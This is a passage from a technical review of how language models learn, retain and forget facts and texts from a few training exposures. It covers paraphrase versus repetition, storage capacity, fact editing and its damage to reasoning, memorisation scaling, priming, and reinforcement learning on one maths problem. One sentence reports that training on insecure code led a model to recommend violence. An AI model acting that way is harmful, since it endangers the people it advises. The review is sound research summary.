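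These results fit the idea that gains accumulate, but they are weak evidence for a spacing threshold. The training text was only 5 billion tokens long, so two mentions in one pass could not have been anywhere near 105 billion tokens apart. The rare facts may simply have had too few exposures, though a threshold of 2.8 billion tokens, as in Chang and colleagues' small-batch runs, could still have mattered for some of them. A sharp threshold would also be hard to see in a smooth curve fitted to thousands of facts at once.

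### Repetition and paraphrase

In Chang and colleagues' experiment, ten verbatim copies produced larger immediate gains than ten paraphrases on all three kinds of test. But the gains from verbatim copies faded faster, and by the end of the first 2,000 steps, copies and paraphrases had produced similar improvements.

Paraphrasing almost closed the gap between the wording and meaning tests. The first-order rule for a training step suggests why. Ten identical copies produce gradients that point in much the same direction, so training on them reinforces the exact wording along with the fact. Ten paraphrases share the fact but not the phrasing, so their updates mostly reinforce the fact. Some of the narrowing, though, comes from the test design, because the model saw the original wording of each paraphrased passage at most once. That made the wording test almost another paraphrase test.

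The evidence that verbatim copies fade faster is mixed. These are the decay constants on the meaning tests, where a higher number means faster forgetting:

| Model and stage of pretraining | Verbatim | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, 170 billion tokens | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 7 billion weights, 500 billion tokens | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 7 billion weights, 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1 billion weights, 500 billion tokens | 0.22 | 0.26 |
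| 1 billion weights, 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion weights, 500 billion tokens, constant learning rate and small batches | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Paraphrasing slowed forgetting in the first two rows, but in the others it made little difference or sped forgetting up. If verbatim copies do fade faster under some conditions, it may be because more of what the model gains from them is specific to one exact sequence of words. Training on ordinary text would then keep disturbing the weights behind that sequence without restoring it. Chang and colleagues use the faster forgetting of verbatim copies to explain why removing duplicates from training data improves models, but their further runs give that explanation little support.

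### Facts that a model can recite but not retrieve

The evidence that varied wording makes a fact usable in the first place is much stronger. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six details, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on the same kinds of question about the other half.

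Models trained on one fixed biography per person learned the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million weights did not do meaningfully better after 1,350 passes over the biographies, whatever fine-tuning settings the researchers tried. Training on five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, raised accuracy to 96.6%. Changing only the wording gave 41%, and putting the same sentences in five different orders gave 70%.

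Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to detect each detail from the model's internal state at several points in a biography. When the model had trained on one fixed biography per person, the classifiers could barely detect the employer until just before the text named it. The model had apparently learned that a person with a particular birth date, birthplace and university works at a particular company. A question that gives only the name leaves out most of those details. When the model had trained on five reordered versions of each biography, the classifiers could detect all six details as soon as the model had processed the name.

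A model trained only on copies of the Port Ellery sentence might similarly connect "green" with the whole string of words from "In 1931" to "painted the tower", and not with Odile Marsh.

Whether one wording of a fact is enough depends partly on what else the model was trained on. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, accuracy also rose for people with a single biography. Even with one biography per person, accuracy was 86.6% when questions about half the people were included in pretraining instead of saved for fine-tuning. Ordinary pretrained models have an advantage over these small models because their training data already describes many people in many ways.

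### How many exposures a fact needs

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used similar biographies in a later part of *Physics of Language Models* to measure how much a model can store. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times, usually in different wording, could store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. They learned nearly all the facts when the total was no more than about 1.8 bits per weight. With 100 exposures to each fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight.

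One person's details amount to about 48 bits, not counting the name. A model with 100 million weights could therefore store roughly 4 million people after 1,000 exposures to each, or 2 million after 100. It takes 1,000 exposures to fill a model close to its limit, but a model can learn a single fact in fewer.

Those models were trained only on biographies. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless text, the capacity for facts with 100 exposures fell by a factor of twenty, which would leave room for the biographies of about 100,000 people. More exposures reduced the loss even with the useless text. Compared with 100 exposures and no useless text, capacity fell threefold with 300 exposures and only 1.3-fold with 1,000. Putting a special marker before every useful passage cut the twentyfold loss to about twofold, apparently because the model learned which text was worth storing.

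Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how accuracy changes with the number of exposures in more natural conditions. They mixed short texts about 2,048 invented facts into ordinary web text and trained models with 360 million weights on about 7 billion tokens. Each fact had 200 to 300 different texts of around 20 tokens, including advertisements, news items and forum replies. In English, accuracy on four-choice questions rose from 34% with no exposures to about 96%. Most of the rise came in the first 300 exposures, and accuracy levelled off at around 1,000.

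The number 1,000 appears in both studies, but for different reasons. Gaber and colleagues' facts would have filled a tiny fraction of their model's capacity, so the slow start was more likely due to dilution, since a 20-token text was only about 1/80,000 of a batch.

How much an exposure helps also depends on whether the fact and the question are in the same language. When Gaber and colleagues questioned a small English–Arabic model in one language, reading a fact in the other language had been worth 0.9% as much as reading it in the language of the question. For a model with 7 billion weights, the figure was 5.9%. To find the cause, they trained models on two copies of English that differed only in the token numbers given to each word. Almost no knowledge passed between the copies. Allen-Zhu and Li, by contrast, found that adding French translations of their English biographies raised accuracy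 to about 40%. French and English share an alphabet and many names, so the two versions would have had many tokens in common.

### Writing facts into a finished model

A developer adding one new fact to a trained model could avoid dilution by training on that fact alone. Saka (2026) tried this in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* with Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights. After one training step on a statement of a new fact, the model gave the new answer only 3% of the time. After twenty passes, it completed the original statement correctly every time but answered only half of the rephrased questions. With the fact in its prompt, it scored 83%.

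A larger model, a version of Qwen with 27 billion weights, failed in a different way. After training on each of 100 facts twenty times, it correctly answered 78% of rephrased questions when they had the same plain question-and-answer layout as the training text, but 30% when Saka put them in the model's normal chat format.

Saka's single step was weaker than a step in ordinary training. It used plain gradient descent without Adam's rescaling, and it changed only one type of weight matrix in the last quarter of the network. Steps of the same kind still taught Qwen3-4B something about a book, apparently its vocabulary and style. With one step on each successive 128 tokens, the model's loss on the text that followed fell by an average of 0.227 nats per token.

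In one test, training a model on a document of about 4,000 tokens didn't help it retrieve particular facts from that document. The model scored 84% with the whole document in its prompt and 32% with only the last 2,000 tokens. When it was first trained on the whole document and then given only those last 2,000 tokens, it scored 31%.

Varied examples work better than repeated statements here too. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models saw the same statement in two fixed formats for 24 steps, while others saw 24 different examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, for one step each.

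They graded each answer both leniently and strictly. Asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, a model might reply that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. A lenient grader would accept this, but a strict one would require the model to conclude that the vessel would melt. After the models saw repeated statements, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the models often stated a fact without applying it. After they saw varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

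Extending the repetition to 192 steps did not consistently improve performance on questions that required applying or combining facts. When the models trained for the same number of steps on 24 different prompts that only asked them to recall or restate the fact, the gap fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. The models therefore didn't need to see examples of a fact being applied to get better at applying it.

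### Adding one fact after another

The difference between learning from repeated statements and learning from varied examples grew when O'Neill and colleagues wrote twenty facts into Qwen3-4B one after another. Under strict grading, the model then correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts after learning from repeated statements, and 46% after learning from varied examples. With a second set of facts, the scores were 3% and 37%.

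One might expect varied examples to create a more durable memory of each fact. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by writing one original fact in either way and then ten later facts in either way. These are the strict scores on the original fact at the end:

| How the model learned the original fact | Later facts from repeated statements | Later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
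| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Nearly all of the difference came from how the model learned the later facts. Varied examples didn't protect the fact they taught, but they did less damage to existing knowledge, possibly because they changed the weights less. Twenty-four steps on the same sentence keep moving the weights in the same direction, so the total change is larger than after 24 steps on different examples. O'Neill and colleagues did not equalise the size of the changes.

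The models still retained part of the lost facts. In 54 cases where a model trained on repeated statements could no longer answer any question about a fact, it typically still had 69% of the original gain in the statement's log-probability. More than two-thirds of the wrong answers contained something from a fact the model had learned later. Chang and colleagues' retention curves wouldn't show this kind of forgetting, because they track only the log-probability of the right ending and not the model's answers.

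### The cost to reasoning

Writing facts into a model this way also damages its other abilities. O'Neill and colleagues tested their model on 100 unrelated questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and following formatting instructions. Its average score fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after they had written twenty facts into it, even with varied examples. Its score for using new facts given in its prompt also fell, from 83.3% to 73.9%. Some of its apparent forgetting may therefore be a general decline.

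Saka found similar harm after training a model on thirty facts in sequence, with twenty passes on each. The model could answer only 23% of rephrased questions about the facts. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, fell from 86.5% to 48.5%, although its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge hardly changed. Much of the fall occurred because the model left out the marker that the grader looks for before the final number, which happened in 94 of 200 answers. Under a more lenient grader that accepted answers without the marker, the score still fell from 86% to 72%, so the model's reasoning had also worsened. With the learning rate cut to a fifth, the model retained less than half as much about the facts and still lost 36 points under the strict grader and 11 under the lenient one.

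The damage depends on what the model is trained to do, not only on how far its weights move. Saka taught Qwen3-8B, a larger model in the same family, a rule for classifying sets of three whole numbers. After twenty passes on a statement of the rule, the model could recite it perfectly but classified new sets no better than chance. In another run, Saka first had the model classify examples with the rule in its prompt, then trained it to give the same judgments without the rule. It then classified new sets almost as well as it had with the rule in its prompt. This training changed the model's weights proportionally more than writing the thirty facts had changed the smaller model's, but the GSM8K score moved by no more than 1.5 points.

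## Whether larger or longer-trained models need fewer exposures

Most measurements so far come from models with at most 8 billion weights, and many current models are far larger and have trained for longer. To determine whether these newer models learn more from each exposure, we have to separate capacity, the total amount a model can store, from rate, the amount it stores per exposure.

A larger model has more weights in which to store information, which easily explains a higher capacity but doesn't by itself explain why the model would learn more from each exposure.

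### Memorising random bits

How quickly a model memorizes is hard to measure with ordinary text, because a larger model also predicts unseen text better. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) avoided this problem in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* by training transformers, the type of network used in nearly all current language models, on random binary sequences. No model can predict a new random sequence better than chance, so any accuracy above 50% comes from memory.

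They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 random bits each and ranked them. During training, the sequence of rank *k* appeared with probability proportional to 1/*k*. This is a Zipfian distribution, which roughly describes how often different words occur in natural language. The top sequence made up about 8% of the training data and the last one less than a millionth. In the longest runs (200,000 steps with 256 sequences per batch), a model saw the top sequence about 4 million times and the last one about 42 times.

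Some of the models had 12 layers and others had one. Nguyen and colleagues counted a sequence as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly, given the true bits before each one. A model can't score 100%, because it needs about 17 bits to tell 100,000 sequences apart. A model that guessed the first 20 bits and knew the rest would average 90%.

The number of memorised sequences grew in proportion to the number of weights. The 12-layer models stored about one sequence per 100 weights, or 1 bit per weight, and the one-layer models stored about half as much. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated about 2 bits per weight for invented biographies. Such estimates depend on the training procedure as well as the network. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that a much smaller model could store the same dataset when every training step used all of the data instead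 of a random sample.

The models seem to have become better at memorising as training went on, an effect that Nguyen and colleagues call meta-memorisation. A sequence that was ten times rarer needed only about a fifth as many exposures in the 12-layer models, and about a seventh as many in the one-layer models. Rare sequences usually cross the 90% threshold later in training, when the models would have had more practice at memorising. Forgetting should have made rare sequences need more exposures, since they have the longest gaps between exposures.

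### How fast the rate grows

The growth of the rate follows from two exponents, one for how the frequency of sequences falls with rank and one for how the number of exposures they need falls. Let $r(t)$ be the number of bits that an exposure at step *t* adds to the memory of a sequence, and $R(t)$ the sum of $r$ over all steps up to *t*. Ignoring forgetting and a constant for the batch size, a sequence with frequency $p_k$ has gained $p_k R(t)$ bits by step *t*. The model has memorised it at step $\tau_k$, when this total reaches the sequence's length:

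$$p_k\,R(\tau_k)\approx 100$$

Frequency falls with rank as $p_k\propto k^{-\rho}$, and the number of exposures needed falls as $n_k\propto k^{-\alpha}$. The number of exposures is proportional to frequency times training time, so $\tau_k\propto n_k/p_k\propto k^{\rho-\alpha}$. If the rate grows as a power of training time, $r(t)\propto t^{\beta}$, then $R(t)\propto t^{\beta+1}$, and the condition becomes

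$$k^{-\rho}\cdot k^{(\rho-\alpha)(\beta+1)}=\text{constant}$$

This can hold at every rank only if the exponents cancel, which requires $(\rho-\alpha)(\beta+1)=\rho$, and therefore

$$\beta=\frac{\alpha}{\rho-\alpha}$$

In this experiment ρ is 1. For the 12-layer models α was about 0.7, so β is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. For the one-layer models α was about 0.85, so β is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Doubling the training time would multiply the gain from one exposure by about 5 for the 12-layer models and about 50 for the one-layer models. β is very sensitive to α when α is close to 1. For the one-layer models, an α of 0.80 instead of 0.85 would give a β of 4, and 0.90 would give 9.

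The exponent was almost the same for models of every size with the same number of layers. The main difference was that the number of exposures needed stopped falling at a lower rank in smaller models than in larger ones.

### Switching to new sequences

To check whether earlier training explains why rare sequences need fewer exposures, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new random ones after 40,000 steps. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training. New sequences needed fewer exposures than old ones of the same rank. The learning rate was constant, so it can't account for the improvement.

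The largest one-layer model, with 57 million weights, memorised some of the new sequences after a single exposure. These were the fastest cases among many sequences of similar rank, which needed more exposures on average. But the sequences were random bits and contained no stock phrases, so Huang and colleagues' explanation for most apparent one-shot recitation doesn't apply here.

A transformer layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes the result separately at each position. In the one-layer models, the improvement seems to come from the attention heads learning a reusable way to identify sequences, while the feed-forward block appears to store the sequences themselves.

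By the end of training, the model had forgotten the original sequences. When Nguyen and colleagues put back the feed-forward weights from just before the switch and kept the final attention weights, the combined model recalled the original sequences better than chance. They also trained simple classifiers to tell 1,000 new sequences apart using the model's internal activity. The classifiers were right more than 80% of the time with the attention heads' output, but less than half the time with the feed-forward block's output. In another test, they froze the attention weights at different points in training and let only the feed-forward block learn new sequences. The block learned better when the attention output separated sequences more clearly.

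Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise faster because their attention heads can pass more information to the feed-forward block. A simplified mathematical model with a bottleneck between the two also recovered faster after a switch, and the advantage grew with the number of heads.

### Larger models trained on language

According to *FictionalQA* (2025), earlier work on language consistently found that larger models memorise more and can do so after fewer repetitions. Much of the evidence on speed comes from *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), in which Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 13 billion weights on repeated passes through about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. They counted how many passes each model needed before its most probable next token was correct for a given share of the training text.

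Larger models needed fewer passes to reach 90%, but models of every size reached 40% in about the same number of passes, within the first few. The advantage of size therefore appeared after many exposures, and the experiment provides little evidence about the first one or two. Among models that fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, smaller models learned faster at first.

This measure also mixes memory with general skill, because a larger model predicts more tokens correctly in text it has never seen. The same problem affects Tirumala and colleagues' result on forgetting. They trained models once on a held-out set of text, continued training on the usual data, and recorded the lowest accuracy on the held-out text afterwards. This minimum was higher in larger models, but it might have been higher even if the models had never seen the text.

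Eichin and colleagues say their results for Pythia models contradict the claim that larger models memorise faster. They measured how early in training each model learned a sample of the texts it could eventually recite. A larger model recites more texts, so its sample probably includes harder ones. It could learn every text sooner than a smaller model does and still show no advantage on average. Tirumala and colleagues gave every model the same text, so the two studies disagree less than it seems. Both report that larger models forget less, but Eichin and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they found weaker overwriting in larger Pythia models.

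A more recent paper, *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, comes closer to testing single exposures. It reports on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights after one epoch of fine-tuning. The share of texts they could recite grew with the number of weights *N* as $N^{0.39}$ to $N^{0.83}$, depending on the dataset. Over this 28-fold range of sizes, the share grew by a factor of 3.7 to 16. But larger models may have started closer to reciting these texts, so this growth does not necessarily mean that each exposure added more.

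### The learning rate as a confounder

Comparing models of different sizes at the same learning rate can favor the larger one. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so adding weights doesn't make each one move less. Suppose two models have gradients of equal length, spread evenly over their weights, but one has seven times as many weights. At the same learning rate and batch size, the first-order rule predicts that an exposure lowers the loss about √7, or 2.6, times as much in the larger model. This is only a rough guide, because gradients in real models differ in other ways. Developers also commonly use lower learning rates for larger models, which would reduce the difference.

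*TRAP* trained Pythia models of different sizes on student essays. At the same learning rate, the largest model memorised the most private details, but lowering its learning rate made it memorise the least. These runs stopped when the loss on unseen text was lowest. With longer training, larger models did memorise more.

Learning rate also complicates the best evidence on facts. Chang and colleagues found that an exposure to an invented fact raised its probability more in a model with 7 billion weights than in one with 1 billion. They trained both at the larger model's learning rate, which removes one difference but doesn't show how the models would compare at the rates their developers chose.

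Tirumala and colleagues' result is harder to attribute to the learning rate. They tried a range of rates on some of their models, and at any given rate the larger ones reached 90% memorisation in fewer passes. That advantage should remain if each model uses the best rate in the range. There is therefore stronger evidence that larger models need fewer repetitions to reach a high level of memorisation than that they gain more from a single exposure.

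### Longer pretraining

The evidence on longer pretraining looks even more contradictory:

| Study | Further training | Time of test | Effect of longer pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Repeated cycles through 23 kinds of fact | After each kind of fact | Better retention |
| Chang and colleagues | Original pretraining data, with up to ten exposures to invented facts | Peak within 50 steps of each exposure | No clear change in the gain |
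| Kim and colleagues | Mostly biomedical abstracts, with ten exposures to invented facts | After all further training | Less learning and more forgetting |

In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) taught BERT and GPT-2 models one kind of fact at a time, such as birthplaces or native languages, and then repeated the cycle. Models that started from random weights forgot each kind of fact almost as soon as they moved on to the next, and repeating the cycle barely helped. Pretrained models also forgot at first but kept more after each cycle.

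Cao and colleagues pretrained their own BERT model and tested it at several stages to see when this ability develops. The model had changed from forgetful to retentive by step 80,000 of 1.5 million, and further pretraining kept improving the final result. Those 80,000 steps cover at most about 21 billion tokens, given 512 sequences per batch and BERT's usual limit of 512 tokens per sequence.

Chang and colleagues tested models that had trained on between 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Models with more training did not clearly gain more from an exposure, even when they all used the same constant learning rate. The latest model forgot somewhat more slowly at its normal learning rate, but not at the constant rate. The earliest version of the 1-billion-weight model learned less steadily than later ones, so the researchers suggested that stable learning may require a minimum amount of pretraining.

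These two results are compatible if most of the improvement comes early. Orhan's finding also suggests this, since a GPT-J model trained on only 143 million tokens learned new sentences about as quickly as the fully trained version. Cao and colleagues found continued improvement after step 80,000, which fits less well, but they measured retention over many repetitions, while Chang and colleagues measured the gain from each exposure.

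An early improvement followed by a plateau would also explain why meta-memorisation doesn't carry over to the later stages of language pretraining. If the gain from an exposure kept growing with a β of 2.3, it would have increased about 150-fold between Chang and colleagues' first and last models. Nguyen and colleagues' models, which had only one kind of sequence to learn, all eventually stopped improving.

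### Why late models might learn less

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, found that the ability to learn new facts declines as pretraining goes on. Their explanation starts from the view that a feed-forward block is a store of "memory vectors", which the model adds together in varying amounts. They measured how evenly a model uses these vectors:

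$$H=-\sum_{l}\sum_{i}p_{l,i}\,\ln p_{l,i}$$

Here $p_{l,i}$ is vector *i*'s share of the total average activity in layer *l*. A layer with four equally active vectors has an entropy of 1.39. If one vector accounts for 97% of the activity and the other three for 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. A model with low entropy concentrates its updates on a few vectors, so new facts are more likely to overwrite old ones.

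This entropy fell throughout pretraining in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights. Kim and colleagues then trained models from different stages on 205,000 biomedical abstracts, mixed with invented passages from Chang and colleagues' dataset that each appeared ten times. Models from later stages improved less on the new facts and lost more of their performance on six standard tests. Those from about halfway through pretraining had the best final results.

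Entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with learning and −0.96 with forgetting. These correlations are weak evidence of a cause, because any two quantities that change steadily during pretraining will be strongly correlated. Kim and colleagues therefore also increased the activity of the less active half of the vectors in the fully pretrained model. The model then learned more and forgot less, but still did worse than a model from the middle of pretraining with similar entropy. Uneven use of memory vectors is probably only part of the explanation.

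Kim and colleagues used the same family of models and nearly the same invented facts as Chang and colleagues, so something else must explain why their results differ. One possible explanation is when they tested the models. Chang and colleagues measured the peak gain soon after an exposure, while Kim and colleagues tested after about 1,600 steps of further training, so the later test measures forgetting as well as learning. This can't be the full explanation, because Chang and colleagues found no increase in forgetting at later stages either.

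The two studies also used different data and learning rates. Chang and colleagues continued with the original pretraining data and restored the optimiser's running averages. Kim and colleagues mainly used a new subject and gave every model the same learning rate. For the last models, this was much higher than the rate at the end of pretraining. But late models also did worse when Kim and colleagues used general web text, larger batches or other learning rates, so no single setting explains the decline.

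They also tested later models. OLMo 7B trained for 557,000 steps, or about 2.5 trillion tokens, and the last version Chang and colleagues tested came about three-fifths of the way through. Some of the decline may happen after that point. Taking both measurements on the same models, from early pretraining to the end, could settle much of the disagreement.

### Applying these results to current models

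The largest model in any of these experiments had 14 billion weights. If the share of recited texts kept growing as $N^{0.39}$ to $N^{0.83}$, it would be 5 to 34 times larger for a model with a trillion weights. The higher figure is impossible for some datasets, because a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights already recited 4.6% of Enron emails after one epoch, and 34 times that would exceed 100%. The growth must slow at some point, but nobody has measured where.

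Size is also a poor guide when comparing models from different developers. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that the share of memorised text rose with the logarithm of model size but differed widely between families, and that more capable models did not always memorise more. The share was nearly 10% for StarCoder, a family of code models, and lowest for the first OLMo models.

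The choice of threshold for counting a string as memorised adds to the uncertainty. In experiments with artificial languages, *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one fixed threshold classed almost every string in a predictable language as memorised and none in an unpredictable one. Under measures that adjust for a string's predictability, the model had memorised nearly all the strings in the unpredictable language. Larger models predict ordinary text better, so a fixed threshold can exaggerate the effect of size.

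For a single exposure, the learning rate and the amount of later training may matter more than the number of weights. Banaei and colleagues reported a figure of 0.0221 nats per token for a model with 1 billion weights. The figure could be higher or lower for a model a thousand times larger, depending partly on how far its developer reduced the learning rate.

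## When a few examples change behaviour elsewhere

Nearly all the tests so far have used the texts a model trained on, or facts from them. But a text can also change a model's answers on other subjects. For example, a model that has read about the Port Ellery lighthouse might start putting green lighthouses in unrelated stories. Other training data has much larger side effects. Training on a single maths problem can double a model's score on a maths test, and training on a few thousand examples of insecure code can lead a model to recommend violence.

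### A new word in the wrong places

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) studied how single words from a new text show up in unrelated answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of twelve keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The 110 texts for each keyword ranged from true statements to fantastical stories and scrambled words. One text about hurricanes ended by claiming that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion.

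The researchers trained a model on one text at a time. In batches of eight, they replaced one ordinary example with the chosen text for 20 to 40 consecutive steps. A model that had learned the hurricane text then described polluted water as often muddy brown, "but it can also be vermilion". It also applied the word to sand and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming, a term from psychology, and measure it with a ratio:

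$$S_{\text{prime}}=\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\frac{p_{\text{after}}(k\mid c)}{p_{\text{before}}(k\mid c)}\right]$$

Here *k* is the keyword and *c* is an unrelated prompt on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". If training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.0001 to 0.01 on every such prompt, the score is 100. A word can therefore have a high score and still be unlikely, although the models produced the keywords more often when the researchers sampled their answers. Training raised a colour's probability much more in answers about colours than in answers about countries or jobs.

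Of eight measurements taken before training, the best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword at the end of its text. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 caused priming, while more probable ones caused very little. This held for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. In the lighthouse example, "green" started with a probability of 0.02, so the sentence should have little effect on other stories. A less probable colour, such as vermilion, might have more effect.

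The relation also held among the 110 texts that shared a keyword. The starting probabilities on the test prompts were identical for those texts, so the relation doesn't arise simply because the ratio favours rare words, which have more room to rise.

When the model saw a text only once every 20 batches, the relation between keyword probability and priming was already clear after three exposures. Each exposure was strong because the text was one of only eight examples in its batch. Priming had not necessarily reached its full size by then.

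### Two ways to reduce priming

Surprising keywords may cause more priming because learning them takes a larger change. Raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to nearly 1 lowers its loss by about 11.5 nats, while starting from 0.1 lowers it by only 2.3. The larger weight changes needed to learn a surprising keyword might also raise its probability in other contexts. If so, priming should increase with memorisation. Sun and colleagues found this during the first five training steps in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and they regard the mechanism as unknown.

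Their first remedy makes the keyword less surprising by rewriting the text around it. One text described ripe bananas as vermilion. In the rewritten version, the banana is "a bright red-orange color, more accurately described as vermilion", so the words just before "vermilion" make it more predictable. The researchers applied this "stepping-stone" method to the 48 texts that caused the most priming. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts.

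Texts chosen for extreme scores tend to score lower on a second test anyway, which may account for some of the drop. But in PaLM-2 the method also worked better than simple paraphrasing or adding the logical consequences of the claim, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

The second remedy changes the weight update instead of the text. After 20 training steps, the researchers compared each weight with its value before training and reversed the largest 8% of the changes. In PaLM-2, this cut the median priming score by 96%. The model still memorised the text, and its predictions on Wikipedia were no worse. Reversing only the largest 4% had a mild effect.

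Sun and colleagues discovered this by accident. They first kept only the largest 15% of the changes and found that both memory and priming survived. When they kept the next largest 15% instead, priming fell. It therefore seems that either the largest changes or the remaining ones can preserve memory of a text, while priming depends mainly on the largest.

### Reinforcement learning on one maths problem

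Sun and colleagues mostly observed unwanted leaks. But in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a case where reinforcement learning on one example, with a program checking the model's answers, improved performance on hundreds of others.

The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model from Alibaba with 1.5 billion weights. Training on a single geometry problem raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six maths tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

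An algebra problem worked nearly as well. It asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Before training, the model usually reached the last step, taking the cube root of 2,048, and 58% of its answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. The dataset's official answer was 12.8.

The model learned from one example, but it was exposed to that example many times. Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem, had the model answer each copy eight times, and then updated the weights eight times before generating new answers. Each of their "steps" therefore includes 1,024 answers and eight weight updates, which this report would count as eight training steps. With the sail problem, the best MATH500 score came after 1,860 of their steps, or about 1.9 million answers and 15,000 weight updates.

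Most of the improvement came much earlier:

| Rounds of training on the sail problem | Answers generated | MATH500 responses with a marked final answer | MATH500 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% |
| 20 | about 20,000 | 83.6% | 53.8% |
| 60 | about 61,000 | 97.4% | 69.8% |
| 500 | about 512,000 | 96.6% | 70.4% |
| 1,300 | about 1.3 million | 96.6% | 72.2% |
| 1,860 | about 1.9 million | 94.2% | 74.0% |

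The third column suggests that the model first learned to finish and present an answer. The test requires the final answer in a box, which the model often failed to provide before training. It repeated itself at the end of up to about 40% of its responses, which could keep it from reaching a final answer. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for giving any answer in the right format, correct or not, its score rose to about 65%. Rewarding correct answers to the sail problem brought it to 72.8% in the comparable run. Roughly four-fifths of the gain may therefore come from learning to complete and format answers.

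Other experiments also produced large gains without teaching the model any mathematics. Twenty rounds of training that only encouraged varied output, with no reward, raised the score to 63.4%. The score reached 64.4% when the official answer was an absurd one that the model never produced, but only 57.0% when it was "4", a wrong answer that the model could learn to give.

Wang and colleagues also put the sail problem and a solution generated by the model into the prompt, without changing any weights. A larger Qwen model, with 7 billion weights, then scored 75.4% on MATH500, up from 51.0%. Reinforcement learning on the same problem had raised its score to 79.2%. If one worked example in the prompt produced most of the gain, the model must already have had most of the mathematics it needed. The smaller model gained less this way, reaching 59.0%.

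### Drawing out an ability or adding one

Wang and colleagues concluded that the original model already had the reasoning ability. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mirage or Method?* by repeating the experiment on tasks unfamiliar to the models. They measured familiarity with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct.

| Model and test | Before training | One selected problem | Full training set |
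|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SynLogic puzzles | 0.8% | 0.8% | 21.0% |

Training on one problem was almost enough for Qwen in mathematics, where it already did well when allowed repeated attempts. Single-problem training didn't help either model on the logic puzzles, although both improved a lot with the full set. Qwen had probably seen some of the maths test before, since it could complete 40% of the MATH500 problems word for word when given the first 80% of each. But training on one problem also raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to 69.2% on a set of invented arithmetic operations, where Wu and colleagues found no sign of earlier exposure.

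The comparison with logic puzzles is flawed because neither model had ever solved the selected puzzle. This kind of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing when all of them are wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore tried two easier puzzles. Qwen initially solved the first in 5 of 16 attempts and the second in 1 of 16. It soon solved both reliably and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on other types. One example can therefore teach a model something about an unfamiliar task, but the benefit extends to a much narrower range of problems.

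Later studies disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds in general. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning. They planted errors in worked solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers' AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, so the model did not seem to develop a clearer internal representation of mistakes. The clearest internal change was at the final answer. These results fit the idea that training selects among existing abilities, though detecting planted errors measures only one part of reasoning.

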